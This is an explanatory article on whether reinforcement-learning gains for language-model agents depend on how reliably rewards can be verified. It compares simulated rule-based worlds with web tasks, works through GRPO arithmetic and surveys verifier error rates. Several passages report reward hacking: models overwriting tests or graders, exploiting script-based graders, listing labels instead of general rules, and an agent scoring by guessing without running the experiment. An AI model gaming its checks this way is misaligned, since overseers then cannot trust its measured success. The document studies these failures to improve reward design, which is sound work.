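# Do reinforcement learning gains depend on how cleanly the reward can be checked? Rule-based tasks and web navigation compared

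## What are a verifiable reward and an uplift from reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program attempts a task and receives a numerical score called a reward, and training then adjusts the program to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers use this method on large language models, the systems that write a chatbot's replies, and on language-model agents, which carry out tasks over many steps by operating a website, a game or a search engine. The reward can come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would like, or from checking the outcome against a rule, a reference answer, a set of tests or the state of the environment. A reward that comes from such a check is called verifiable.

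Agents have gained a great deal from reinforcement learning in simulated worlds with explicit rules, and rather less on websites. One explanation is that explicit rules make success easier to check than it is on the web. To judge this explanation, we need to know how the training procedure uses the reward, because people use "noisy reward" to mean at least three different things.

### How a reward at the end changes an agent

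A language model only reads and writes text, so a developer has to connect its output to software that can act. *AgentGym-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual loop. The model receives an instruction and a first observation, for instance a simplified text version of a web page. It writes some reasoning and then an action, such as a click on a numbered link. Software executes the action and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats until the model stops or runs out of turns (15 on the paper's web tasks, 20 in its simulated worlds). One complete attempt is called a rollout. The environment returns a reward, a number between 0 and 1, only when the rollout ends.

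One web task was to open a trending post on a forum called "pittsburgh" and subscribe to it. Before reinforcement learning, the model opened the forum and then clicked the same piece of text repeatedly until it ran out of turns, scoring 0. After training, it ran into a "page not found" error, went back, searched for the forum's name, opened the first post and clicked the subscribe button, scoring 1.

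Nothing in the score of 1 marks which click mattered. The training procedure deals with this crudely, by treating the whole rollout alike. If π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes action a in situation s, the basic update follows the gradient

∇J = E[ r(τ) · Σₖ ∇ log π(aₖ | sₖ) ]

where τ is the rollout, r(τ) its reward, and the sum runs over every action in it. Each action gets a push of a size that depends on the final reward, including the pointless ones. Over many rollouts a pointless click turns up in failures about as often as in successes, and its pushes roughly cancel once the procedure compares attempts with one another. A useful click turns up more often in successes, so its probability grows.

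### The GRPO advantage, worked for eight rollouts

The comparison between attempts is the job of Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. An older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network, typically about as large as the model itself, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO drops that network. The model attempts the same task several times, and the average reward of the group serves as the expectation. Each rollout then receives an advantage:

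A = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Every token (word or word fragment) that the model wrote in the rollout gets the same A. Training makes those tokens more likely if A is positive and less likely if it is negative. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies the formula unchanged to whole multi-turn rollouts.

If two of eight rollouts on a task succeed, and the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25. *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) calculates the standard deviation by dividing the sum of squared deviations by the group size. Here, the two successes contribute 2 × 0.75² = 1.125 and the six failures 6 × 0.25² = 0.375, for a total of 1.5. Dividing by 8 gives 0.1875, and the square root is 0.433. Each success therefore gets 0.75/0.433 = +1.73 and each failure −0.25/0.433 = −0.58. The two positive values and six negative values sum to zero before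 rounding.

The same arithmetic for other groups of eight gives:

| Successes out of 8 | Advantage of a success | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

When only one attempt at a task succeeds, training reinforces it more strongly than it would reinforce each of four successes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on these methods, attributes this to dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, which shrinks when nearly all attempts end the same way.

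In the top and bottom rows, all eight rollouts receive the same reward, so each reward equals the mean and every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every advantage is then zero, and the model learns nothing from the task, whether it failed eight times or succeeded eight times. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, note that such groups are common even when the checker is correct, and that a GRPO variant called DAPO discards them. Wang and colleagues go further, ranking tasks by how much the reward varies across attempts and by default keeping only the most variable quarter. In their PPO runs on Frozen Lake, a small grid game, keeping the most variable half was enough to prevent a training collapse that otherwise began after about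 100 steps.

If the eight attempts in a group are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that they all succeed or all fail is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is about 10% when p is 25%, 66% when p is 5%, and 92% when p is 1%.

### Verifiers and their errors

The verifier is the program or model that decides whether an attempt succeeded and so sets the reward. *Tulu 3* (November 2024) named this approach reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), though earlier work had already used answer checking to train mathematical skill. In the standard recipe, a learned model of human preferences supplies the reward. *Tulu 3* replaced that model with a fixed function that gives 10 points for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Its training set held roughly 30,000 prompts, a mix of mathematics problems with known answers and instructions with checkable constraints.

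*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, popularised the method in January 2025. The company trained its R1-Zero model with GRPO, without the usual stage of supervised training first. Rewards came from answer matching in mathematics and test cases in programming, plus an equally weighted reward for putting the reasoning in the required format. The company did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks because of reward hacking, in which the model in training finds outputs that score well without doing the task.

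A rule can also be wrong. A verifier produces a false positive when it rewards a failed attempt and a false negative when it rejects a successful one. Gupta and Joshi give an example of each. A string-matching checker may reject "0.5" because the reference answer is "1/2", and some LLM judges (language models used as verifiers) have approved a response consisting of a single colon. Counting these errors requires comparing the verifier's verdicts with gold labels, which are careful judgements of success, usually made by people.

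A single verifier error changes the advantage of every rollout in the worked group, where two of eight rollouts truly succeed. With a correct verifier, each success gets +1.73 and each failure gets −0.58. If the verifier also accepts one failure, that rollout's advantage rises to +1.29, the two real successes drop by a quarter to the same value, and the other five rollouts get −0.77. If the verifier instead rejects one of the two successes, that rollout drops to −0.38 and the other success rises to +2.65.

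Over a long training run, the pattern of the verifier's errors matters as well as their number. A random error does not depend on what the attempt looks like, so the model cannot learn to trigger it. A systematic error recurs whenever the task or the attempt has a certain property, such as a format or a keyword. Theorists often summarize random errors with the Youden index (the share of successes the verifier accepts minus the share of failures it accepts), but this number does not show whether the model can learn to produce the errors.

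### Uplift, and why the test has to be held out

Uplift is the change in a model's success rate after reinforcement learning, compared with the same model before it. Measuring it requires held-out tasks, which were not used in training, because the training reward can rise without the model getting much better at the task. Gupta and Joshi list a case in which leaky unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points while held-out accuracy barely changed. For their web experiments, Xi and colleagues trained on 372 tasks and tested on 50 others, so each test task accounts for two percentage points of the success rate. Held-out tasks don't correct for a faulty verifier. If the same kind of check scores both the training and test tasks, its mistakes can count as uplift.

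R1-Zero's success rate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong school pupils, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over training, an uplift of 62.3 percentage points. *Tulu 3* reports much smaller uplifts. Its 8-billion-parameter model went from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH, a harder set. Its 70-billion-parameter model stayed at 93.5% on GSM8K, where it had little left to gain.

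Both projects checked final answers in mathematics against a reference, which is about as clean as a reward can be, yet one uplift is nearly twenty times the largest of the others. The comparison does not isolate a cause, because the runs differ in model, test and length of training, and *Tulu 3* started from a model that had already been tuned in two stages. It does show that a clean reward is not enough to produce a large uplift, so a small uplift is weak evidence that the reward could not be checked cleanly.

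### The environments and the claim

Seven settings recur in the research on agents:

- TextCraft is a text game modelled on Minecraft, in which the agent gathers ingredients and combines them by given recipes to make a target item.
- BabyAI is a grid world of rooms, doors and coloured objects, with instructions such as "go to the red ball".
- SciWorld (in full, ScienceWorld) is a text simulator of school science, where the agent boils water, wires circuits or looks for the animal with the longest life span.
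- ALFWorld is a text version of household chores, paired with a simulated 3D home.
- WebShop is a mock online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a product that fits a written request.
- Search-based question answering gives the agent a search engine and a factual question, often one that takes several searches to answer.
- WebArena is a set of self-hosted websites (a shop, a forum, a code-hosting service, a map, a content manager) for which *WebArena* (2023) supplies 812 tasks and a program to check the result of each.

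WebArena's rewards are verifiable too. *ColorBrowserAgent* (2026) explains that WebArena scores some tasks by comparing the agent's answer with a reference, occasionally with a language model's help, and others by inspecting the final state of the site or its database. The simulated worlds and the web therefore differ in how often the check is right.

Xi and colleagues trained the same small open models in five of these settings and found the largest gains in TextCraft, BabyAI and SciWorld, and moderate gains on WebArena and search. They concluded that the structure of the environment largely determines how efficient reinforcement learning is, and that it works best where "clear feedback and successful pathways can be readily discovered through exploration".

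A stronger claim based on the same pattern is that the uplift depends on how reliably a program can tell success from failure, and that models trained on checkable rewards will meet the same limit in real use, where requests seldom come with a checker. This goes well beyond the original explanation by Xi and colleagues, which has little to do with checkers. They point to the complexity of real websites, plans with many steps and noisy information from search engines. "Clear feedback" could include an accurate verifier, but their comparison changes the environment, the tasks and the verifier all at once, so it does not show which of them made the difference.

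### Three things called noise

Verifier error is the sense that the stronger claim needs. The attempt succeeded or failed, and the verdict is wrong.

Environment noise is unpredictable behaviour in the world the agent acts in, such as a page failing to load or a search returning irrelevant results. *WebATLAS* (2025) counts unexpected environment failures among the realistic features of WebArena-Lite, a smaller, quality-controlled selection of WebArena tasks. If an agent has a sound plan but a page fails to load, the task can fail and the verifier correctly reports 0. In the GRPO formula, that rollout has the same effect as a false negative because it discourages good behaviour, but the verifier has no error to fix.

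Tasks with explicit rules can also have this kind of noise. Wang and colleagues trained agents on Frozen Lake, where moves have partly random results, and on Bandit, a choice between two options with random payouts. Both tasks are tiny and fully specified. On Bandit, a model with half a billion parameters reached 100% on a pair of options it had not seen in training, so noisy feedback does not always prevent learning, at least in a task this small.

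Strictly speaking, rare success is a separate problem from noise. Even with a flawless verifier and a fully predictable environment, a model can learn almost nothing if nearly every group consists of eight failures. Group size also matters. Xi and colleagues sampled four rollouts per task on WebArena and eight in the other settings. If a model succeeds on one attempt in ten, all the rollouts in a group have the same outcome about 66% of the time for groups of four and 43% for groups of eight. This difference alone could explain some of WebArena's smaller gain.

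Whether the stronger claim is true depends on which of these limits the uplift on web tasks. If it is verifier error, a better checker should raise the uplift with nothing else changed. A better checker would not fix dead pages or help a model that never succeeds. Such a model needs more attempts per task, easier tasks at first, or a warm start (supervised training on demonstrations before reinforcement learning). The forecast about deployment also depends on the cause, because a better starting model makes success less rare but does not fix a faulty verifier.

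In practice the causes also compound. If all eight rollouts fail on a hard web task and the verifier is perfect, the group has no effect on training. If the verifier wrongly accepts one of the eight, that failed attempt receives an advantage of +2.65, the largest in the table, and is the only behaviour that training reinforces on that task.

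## Which properties of a task make its reward verifiable?

In *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law* (2025), Jason Wei observes that some tasks are much easier to verify than to solve. A sudoku, for example, takes a long time to solve but can be checked quickly. Other tasks are harder to verify, and checking every fact in an article can take longer than writing it. Preparation can make verification easier, as when somebody writes an answer key for competition mathematics problems or tests for a program.

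Wei turned this into a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. The blogger NOTA6 (2026), in *凡是容易验证的事情,都会被AI做掉* (roughly, "Whatever is easy to verify, AI will do"), summarises his conditions for verifiability:

- The task has an objective right and wrong.
- One check takes a few seconds.
- The checker can process many candidate answers at once.
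- The result of the check correlates closely with real quality (low noise).
- The reward is continuous, so it can rank answers instead of only passing or failing them.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave a shorter list, quoted in Willison (2025). He describes verifiability as how far an AI system can "practice" something, and says the environment must be resettable (a new attempt can start), efficient (the model can make many attempts) and rewardable (an automated process can score any attempt).

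These essays give less support than they seem to for the claim that gains depend on accurate checking. Speed, bulk checking and resets determine how much practice a model gets. Only Wei's low-noise condition concerns whether the checker is right, and a checker that was wrong half the time would still meet Karpathy's "rewardable" condition. Someone who accepted both essays could attribute the smaller gains on the web to slow page loads. Wei's law is also best read as a rule of thumb, because neither verifiability nor ease of training has an agreed unit.

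### Seven properties that can come apart

A task can meet some of these conditions and fail others, so it helps to split them up. "Low noise" in particular covers several different problems. The program may be unable to see the facts that matter, the check may leave out part of what somebody wanted, or the model may learn to exploit it. Separating these gives seven properties:

- Agreed truth: informed people who saw everything would give the same verdict.
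- A readable end state: the program has access to the facts that decide the verdict.
- A complete specification: the check covers everything the person wanted.
- Cheap and fast checking: the verdict costs little next to the attempt itself.
- Repeatability after a reset: another attempt can start from the same situation.
- Partial credit: the reward distinguishes a near miss from a hopeless attempt.
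- Resistance to gaming: no attempt that training is likely to find scores well without succeeding.

People may agree on what counts as success in a task even when a program can't check the end state. For example, an email either reached its recipient or didn't, but a program with access only to the sender's screen can't determine which. A checker also needs more than accuracy on ordinary attempts to resist gaming. It might judge 99% of those attempts correctly, but training could then make the kinds it misjudges common.

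### Five rewards, step by step

ALFWorld, the household text game, comes close to the ideal because the simulator keeps a record of every object. *VICT* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which presents a method for tracing which actions satisfied which part of a check, gives the example of heating an egg and putting it on a countertop. The agent finds no egg in the fridge, takes one of three from a countertop, heats it in the microwave and moves it to a countertop. The verifier then tests whether the object is an egg, has been heated and is on a countertop.

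*VH-GPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives a training reward of 10 if all the conditions hold and 0 otherwise, and subtracts 0.1 for each invalidly formatted action. The task reward has no partial credit, so an agent that heats the egg but leaves it in the sink gets the same 0 as one that picks up a potato. This reward is hard to game because it depends on where the egg is, not on what the agent writes about it.

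ALFWorld can also be reset to the middle of an attempt, not just to the start. When all eight rollouts on a task fail, *VH-GPO* restores an intermediate state from one of them and lets a second, frozen model try to finish from there. If the environment confirms success, the method finds the earliest point at which the original model can take over and finish alone, then trains on the result. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success from 59.4% under ordinary GRPO to 94.8%. Ordinary GRPO reached only 64.3% when given four more attempts after such failures. The verifier was identical in all these runs, so a cleaner reward can't explain the difference. The method needs an environment that can return to an earlier state, which a live shop doesn't allow after a purchase.

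WebShop, the mock online shop, gives 0 until the agent buys something and then calculates a score:

score = type match × (matched attributes + matched options + price met) / (requested attributes + requested options + 1)

The type match runs from 0 to 1 and measures whether the purchase is the right kind of product. "Price met" is 1 if the price is within the budget and 0 otherwise.

In a failed purchase from the *VICT* paper, the request was for a men's tuxedo shirt in a given colour and size, under $40, with a list of fabrics and fits. The agent bought a T-shirt in the right colour and size and within the budget. Suppose the shop's record lists four attributes (short sleeves, polyester cotton, elastic waist, regular fit), the T-shirt matches only the sleeves, and its type match is 0.5. Counting attributes, then colour and size, then price, the score is 0.5 × (1 + 2 + 1)/(4 + 2 + 1) = 0.29.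 A tuxedo shirt missing one attribute would score 1 × (3 + 2 + 1)/7 = 0.86.

Training does not have to use the graded score. *VH-GPO* keeps it for evaluation, but in training gives a reward of 10 for a perfect purchase and 0 for anything else, so the T-shirt and the nearly right tuxedo shirt would both get 0. The choice between graded and all-or-nothing scoring also affects how good an agent looks. After ordinary GRPO training, the paper's 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 86.0 out of 100 on the graded score but made a perfect purchase only 71.6% of the time.

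The tuxedo request is also contradictory, since it specifies both a loose fit and a slim fit, and both long and short sleeves. A shop assistant would ask what the customer meant. The formula applies an explicit rule and produces a precise number regardless, but that number may not reflect what anybody wanted.

Mathematical answer checkers extract the final answer from a response, normalise its format and compare it with a stored reference. Suppose the reference is 3/4 and the response ends with "so the probability is 75%". The checker has to find "75%", convert it to a number and match it to 3/4. If any of these steps fails, it rejects a correct answer. The checker ignores the working, so a lucky guess gets full reward. Gupta and Joshi count that as a false positive only if the designer wanted valid reasoning as well as the right number.

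These checks all require the stored reference. The essay *rethinking verifiability* distinguishes problems that include their own check, such as a coding task with self-contained tests, from problems that need privileged information, such as competition mathematics with an answer key. When a model is in use, it can run the tests included with a task, but it has no answer key.

Unit tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. Suppose the task is to return the largest number in a list, and the tests are [3, 1, 2], which should give 3, and [5], which should give 5. A program that always returns the first number is wrong, but it passes both tests because the largest number comes first in each list.

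Rewards are harder to verify on live websites, because the developer usually can't read the site's database and an open-ended request has no stored answer. In *OpenWebRL*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained agents on such sites using an LLM judge, with fixed rules for the obvious cases. A rollout that ends because of repeated format errors gets −1, and one that crashes, runs out of steps or stops without a final answer gets 0. The judge scores the rest from the task, the final answer, three recent screenshots and a log of the agent's actions with the browser's feedback. The log is the judge's only record of pages not shown in those screenshots.

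The judge outputs SUCCESS or NOT SUCCESS, and a short program converts this to 1 or 0. The program has to look for "NOT SUCCESS" first, because a negative verdict also contains the word "SUCCESS". If the judge times out, training can drop the rollout so that the judge's failure doesn't count as the agent's. A typical run needed 43,200 calls to the default judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which cost about $545, or 1.3 cents per call.

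To save money, Yang and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter judge to imitate GPT-4.1. It agreed with GPT-4.1 on 89.8% of 500 held-out rollouts, though this doesn't show how often either model is right. When they used an untuned 8-billion-parameter model as the judge instead, the training reward rose higher but success on the test tasks was much lower, which is the usual sign of gaming the reward.

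The five rewards compare as follows:

| Property | ALFWorld | WebShop | Mathematical answer | Unit tests | LLM judge on a live site |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed truth | Yes | Mostly, though requests can be contradictory | Yes | Yes, if the task is clear | Often debatable |
| Readable end state | Full simulator state | Record of the purchased product | Final answer only | Program outputs | Final answer, three screenshots, action log |
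| Complete specification | Yes, for the stated goal | Listed attributes, options and price | Leaves out the reasoning | Only as far as the tests reach | Plain-language request |
| Cheap and fast | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually | About 1.3 cents a call |
| Repeatable after a reset | Yes, even from mid-task | Yes, even from mid-task | Yes | Yes, in a clean copy | New browser, but the site may have changed |
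| Partial credit | No | Yes, unless training removes it | Usually no | Possible, by counting passed tests | No, in *OpenWebRL* |
| Resistance to gaming | High | Lower if near misses earn reward | Fairly high, apart from format tricks and guesses | Depends on the tests | Depends heavily on the judge |

The WebShop column looks more like ALFWorld's than the live website's. Web navigation can therefore be rewarded by explicit rules if the developer controls the website. WebArena's developers also control its sites.

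### Rule-based checks can still be wrong

A rule always gives the same result for the same input, but that result can be wrong. Gupta and Joshi identify four sources of error: the reference, the extraction and configuration of the checker, the checker itself, and the model's access to it.

The reference used to check an answer can itself be wrong. Audits found that 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, were wrong, as were about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a set of ratings for individual steps in mathematical solutions. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors.

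A checker's configuration can greatly change how many correct answers it accepts. One audit gave four configurations of widely used mathematical checkers the same rewritten versions of correct answers. The strictest accepted 53.8% and the most lenient 95.2%. Two configurations of the same library disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites. For one configuration, whitespace and punctuation accounted for 93% of the failures on formats it was supposed to handle. Changing how the checker extracts the answer can move a model's score on the MATH problem set by up to 10 points, which is more than any gain *Tulu 3* reported on mathematics.

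A checker that is accurate on ordinary attempts offers little protection if the model can alter it. Some coding environments let the model overwrite the tests or the program that runs them, and some models learn to do so. Agents also find shortcuts without that access. When 13 frontier models used tools under script-based graders, their exploit rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%. Hardening the graders reduced the exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8% without changing task success.

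### Which way do the errors lean?

When answer matchers make mistakes, they mostly reject correct answers. On mathematics, Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of accepted answers are correct. Recall, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts, averages between 0.86 and 0.93. On general science questions, it falls to between 0.35 and 0.58, so the same kind of rule rejects roughly half of the correct answers. A separate audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct, usually with an unexpected language, format or notation. The audit left out accepted responses, so this figure is not the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects.

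Test suites tend to make the opposite error and accept wrong solutions. When researchers expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, models' measured success fell by as much as 28.9%. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, an automated attacker allowed repeated tries found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks, compared with 18.4% on a single try. These two rates measure how vulnerable the tests are to a determined search, and an ordinary agent would pass with a wrong patch less often.

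Longer test suites also produce errors. The original tests of MBPP, another set of programming problems, accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected, but on inspection only about half of those programs were wrong.

LLM judges also lean towards accepting, and the survey gives enough paired error rates to compare them with a rule. The last column below is the Youden index, calculated from the other two as 1 minus both error rates:

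| Checker and material | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, on the MATH-500 problems | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| LLM verifier, on the MATH-500 problems | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
| Weak LLM judge, medical grading criteria | 10.3% | 6.8% | 0.83 |
| Weak LLM judge, science grading criteria | 19.8% | 4.4% | 0.76 |
| AceMath-7B-RM, a learned reward model | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

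Only the first two rows share a set of problems, and the rule is clearly better on those problems. The other rows use different standards of correctness. A panel of frontier models supplied the correct verdicts for the grading criteria, and the wrong answers for AceMath-7B-RM were synthetic corruptions.

A judge that does well on average can still fail badly on particular inputs. Some judges accept responses that contain no answer, only a single symbol or a stock opening for a chain of reasoning. On average, Llama-3-70B accepted such responses 80.6% of the time, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and o1 6.0%. Larger judges were not reliably safer. Simple patterns fooled verifiers that write out their verdict as text in up to 77.9% of cases, while verifiers that only classify the answer stayed robust. Judges also tend to make the same mistakes, so a panel of nine frontier models was equivalent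 to only about two independent votes.

Model-based verifiers are usually lenient, but AceMath-7B-RM rejects far more correct answers than it accepts wrong ones. Test suites are usually lenient too, but when a language model wrote tests to repair weak suites, 61.9% of its tests were defective and rejected the reference solution. Mathematical checkers are normally strict, but one accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference was 10,000 or more.

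A precise rule can also test the wrong thing. In one logic benchmark, the model must work out a general rule from examples, but the checker tests only whether it labels the examples correctly. On up to 74% of the hard tasks, one model trained on this reward listed the labels instead of giving a general rule. Lean, a program that checks formal proofs mechanically, has a similar weakness, even though it is about as strict as a checker can be. It certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly. An audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 defects, including trivial statements that inflate scores and unprovable ones that lower them.

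Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of a checker's errors depends more on what it tests and who built it than on whether it is a rule or a model. A fair first guess about an unfamiliar reward is that answer matchers tend to reject correct answers, while tests and judges tend to accept wrong ones. The exceptions to this pattern support Gupta and Joshi's conclusion, so the guess doesn't replace comparing a sample of the reward's verdicts with gold labels.

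The timing and difficulty of that sample also matter, because almost all of these rates come from fixed collections of outputs, and training changes the outputs. One verifier that worked without reference answers caught 68% of wrong answers at first, but only 17% as the model producing them got stronger. It also rejected 49.0% of correct answers on the hardest quarter of problems, compared with 0.6% on the easiest. Those measurements come from outside reinforcement learning, and Gupta and Joshi hypothesize that reference-based checkers drift in the same way. If they do, a checker that looks accurate on tasks the model already solves could be much worse on hard tasks, where most of the remaining improvement would have to come from.

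WebArena's mix of answer matching and state checks could err in either direction, and only an audit of its own tasks can settle which.

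## Where did reinforcement learning help most and least across five environments?

The evidence for a contrast between rule-based worlds and the web comes mainly from the five experiments by Xi and colleagues. The gains in TextCraft and SciWorld exceeded those in WebArena by too much to be explained by chance in the test sample. But the training settings also differed, and WebArena's were less favourable.

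### How the training worked

Xi and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B, open models with roughly 3 and 7 billion parameters. Both had already been trained to follow instructions, but neither had a warm start.

The researchers also tried their own variant, ScalingInter-RL, on the 7B model. It limits attempts to a few turns at first and raises the limit in stages. On WebArena, the limit was 8 turns for the first 80 training steps (model updates), 12 for the next 80 and 15 after that.

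Training started with a low turn limit because a higher one made it unstable. On the search task, a limit of 10 turns gave higher rewards early on, but the agent then began repeating redundant actions and the reward collapsed. A limit of 5 turns was stable, but the reward levelled off. Starting with a low limit lets the model master easy tasks before it has enough turns to drift into redundant actions. The exact schedule mattered little on the search task, where seven versions scored between 36.8% and 39.1%.

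### The scores

These are the success rates on the test tasks, in percent:

| Environment | 7B untrained | 7B, GRPO | 7B, ScalingInter | 3B untrained | 3B, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 9.76 | 22.00 | 26.00 | 10.00 | 18.00 |
| Search | 18.75 | 34.00 | 38.25 | 13.50 | 25.75 |
| TextCraft | 42.00 | 89.00 | 91.00 | 14.00 | 75.00 |
| BabyAI | 66.67 | 92.22 | 96.67 | 52.22 | 93.33 |
| SciWorld | 1.50 | 50.50 | 57.00 | 1.00 | 22.50 |

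With ordinary GRPO, the 7B model gained 49.0 percentage points on SciWorld, 47.0 on TextCraft, 25.6 on BabyAI, 15.3 on search and 12.2 on WebArena. The 3B model gained most on TextCraft (61.0 points), followed by BabyAI (41.1), SciWorld (21.5), search (12.3) and WebArena (8.0). WebArena came last and search second to last at both sizes, while the order of the three simulated worlds changed. ScalingInter-RL added 2 to 6.5 points in every environment and did not change the 7B ranking.

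Measuring these gains in percentage points favors environments with a low starting score. The 7B model already solved two thirds of the BabyAI tasks, so no training method could have added more than 33 points there.

The paper exists in two versions with the same main scores. In the first version, the text gives the 7B model's WebArena score after GRPO as 16, but the table gives 22. The results for the individual sites add up to 22, and the text of the later version, which Xi and colleagues submitted to the ICLR 2026 conference, also gives 22. The first version has two TextCraft scores for the same model, 83 and 89, and the later version uses 89.

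### What Xi and colleagues credit

The first version attributes the larger gains in the simulated worlds to their "clear rules and explicit cause-and-effect" and to successes that can be found through exploration. The later version shortens the explanation for the smaller gains to "task complexity and potential noisy feedback".

That last phrase is the closest either version comes to citing the reward as a cause, but it's ambiguous. "Feedback" could mean the score, or it could mean the pages and search results that the agent reads along the way, which the first version describes as noisy. Neither version measures how often a verifier was wrong. The explanation is a reasonable reading of five results, but Xi and colleagues did not set out to test it.

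### Rules scored the web tasks too

If the search task had used an LLM judge and the simulated worlds had used rules, the comparison would at least have pitted two kinds of checker against each other. It probably didn't. Xi and colleagues took their questions from seven datasets, following the setup of *Search-R1* (2025), an earlier project that trained models to use a search engine. That project's reward was a plain rule:

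r = EM(predicted answer, reference answer)

The EM (exact match) function tests whether the answer extracted from the response is the same string as the stored answer. *Search-R1* avoided a learned reward model, partly because large-scale training is sensitive to the form of the reward and partly because such a model requires extra computation. Xi and colleagues don't spell out their own search reward, so their use of exact match is an inference.

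One example from the search environment supports this. The agent was asked who Harriet Hemings's maternal grandfather was and answered "Thomas Jefferson", which the environment marked incorrect. The agent kept searching and eventually answered "John Wayles", which the environment accepted. The environment evidently had a stored answer and could flag a mistake during an attempt, whereas submitting an answer on WebArena ends the attempt. By that standard, the search task had unusually clear feedback, but its gains were still small.

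An exact-match check would reject "Wayles" as an answer, though. Verifier error could therefore have lowered the scores on the search tasks, but nobody counted the wrongly rejected answers.

In both WebArena failures that Xi and colleagues chose to show, the agent was at fault rather than the verifier. Asked who gave 4 or 5 stars to phone cases from a particular brand, the trained agent found the products, then clicked on an image, hovered over it, scrolled, typed "4 or 5" into a rating label and ran out of turns. The verifier correctly gave it 0. In the second example, the agent looked through a shop's marketing menus for complaints about a skipping rope and gave up. Two selected cases can't show how often failures are the agent's fault, but a better verifier would not have made either attempt a success.

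### SciWorld's check can reward a shortcut

Two attempts by the trained agent make it doubtful that SciWorld is the best example of a clean reward, even though the 7B model gained the most there.

In the first, the agent had to measure the melting point of water, then select a red box if the result was above −10°C or a green one if it was below. It picked up the thermometer, failed twice to set the simulator's focus to the water, and then recalled that ice melts at 0°C. It correctly selected the red box but scored 0, presumably because it had skipped a required step.

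In the second, the agent had to determine whether sodium chloride conducts electricity, then put it in a yellow box if it does or a purple box if it doesn't. The agent found the salt, recalled that it is nonconductive, and put it in the purple box without ever building a circuit. This time it scored 100.

Whether the second verdict is a false positive depends on what the designer wanted, as with a lucky guess in mathematics. The question matters because conductivity tasks supplied half of SciWorld's gain. The published percentages fit a test set of 200 tasks, 83 of them about conductivity. GRPO training raised the 7B model's total by 98 tasks, including a rise from 0 to 49 solved conductivity tasks. If the other conductivity tasks also offer two boxes, an agent that reliably finds the substance and then picks a box at random will succeed about half the time, not far below the trained model's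 59%. Some of the gain surely reflects better navigation and object handling, which the untrained model was bad at, but the score doesn't show that the model learned to test conductivity.

### The same checker, very different gains

Within these environments, tasks with the same kind of verifier don't improve by similar amounts, so the verifier's reliability is probably not the main influence on how much reinforcement learning helps.

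TextCraft grades its tasks by depth, the number of crafting layers between the raw ingredients and the target item. After GRPO, the 7B model's success rate rose from 81% to 100% at depth 1, from 41% to 98% at depth 2 and from 0% to 72% at depth 3. At depth 4 it stayed at 0%, though ScalingInter-RL reached 33%, apparently one task out of three. On SciWorld, the trained model solved two thirds of the tasks that involve finding something, up from none, but still none of the chemistry-mixing tasks. Among the search datasets, scores rose from 6% to 36% on 2Wiki but stayed at 26% on Bamboogle.

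The training algorithm also made a large difference. The later version reports SciWorld results for PPO and for REINFORCE++, a method that normalizes rewards across a whole batch instead of within each task's group:

| Algorithm (7B model) | TextCraft | BabyAI | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 42.00 | 66.67 | 1.50 |
| PPO | 68.00 | 86.66 | 10.83 |
| REINFORCE++ | 73.00 | 84.44 | 13.63 |
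| GRPO | 89.00 | 92.22 | 50.50 |

With PPO, SciWorld gained 9.3 points, less than WebArena gained with GRPO. The PPO and REINFORCE++ scores for SciWorld don't correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 200, so the test set or the averaging may have differed. Even so, the supposed advantage of explicit rules shrinks a lot when the optimizer changes, although SciWorld's rules stay the same. Xi and colleagues give no WebArena scores for algorithms other than GRPO.

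### Five experiments with different settings

WebArena also had less favourable training settings. The turn limits below come from the later version, which lists training and testing limits separately. The numbers of test tasks for the three simulated worlds are inferred from the published percentages, and the step counts are approximate readings of the reward curves.

| Setting | WebArena | Search | TextCraft | BabyAI | SciWorld |
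|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts per task | 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Learning rate | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Turn limit, GRPO training | 15 | 5 | 30 | 20 | 20 |
| Turn limit, testing | 15 | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Training steps | 300 | 300 | 300 | 400 | 600 |
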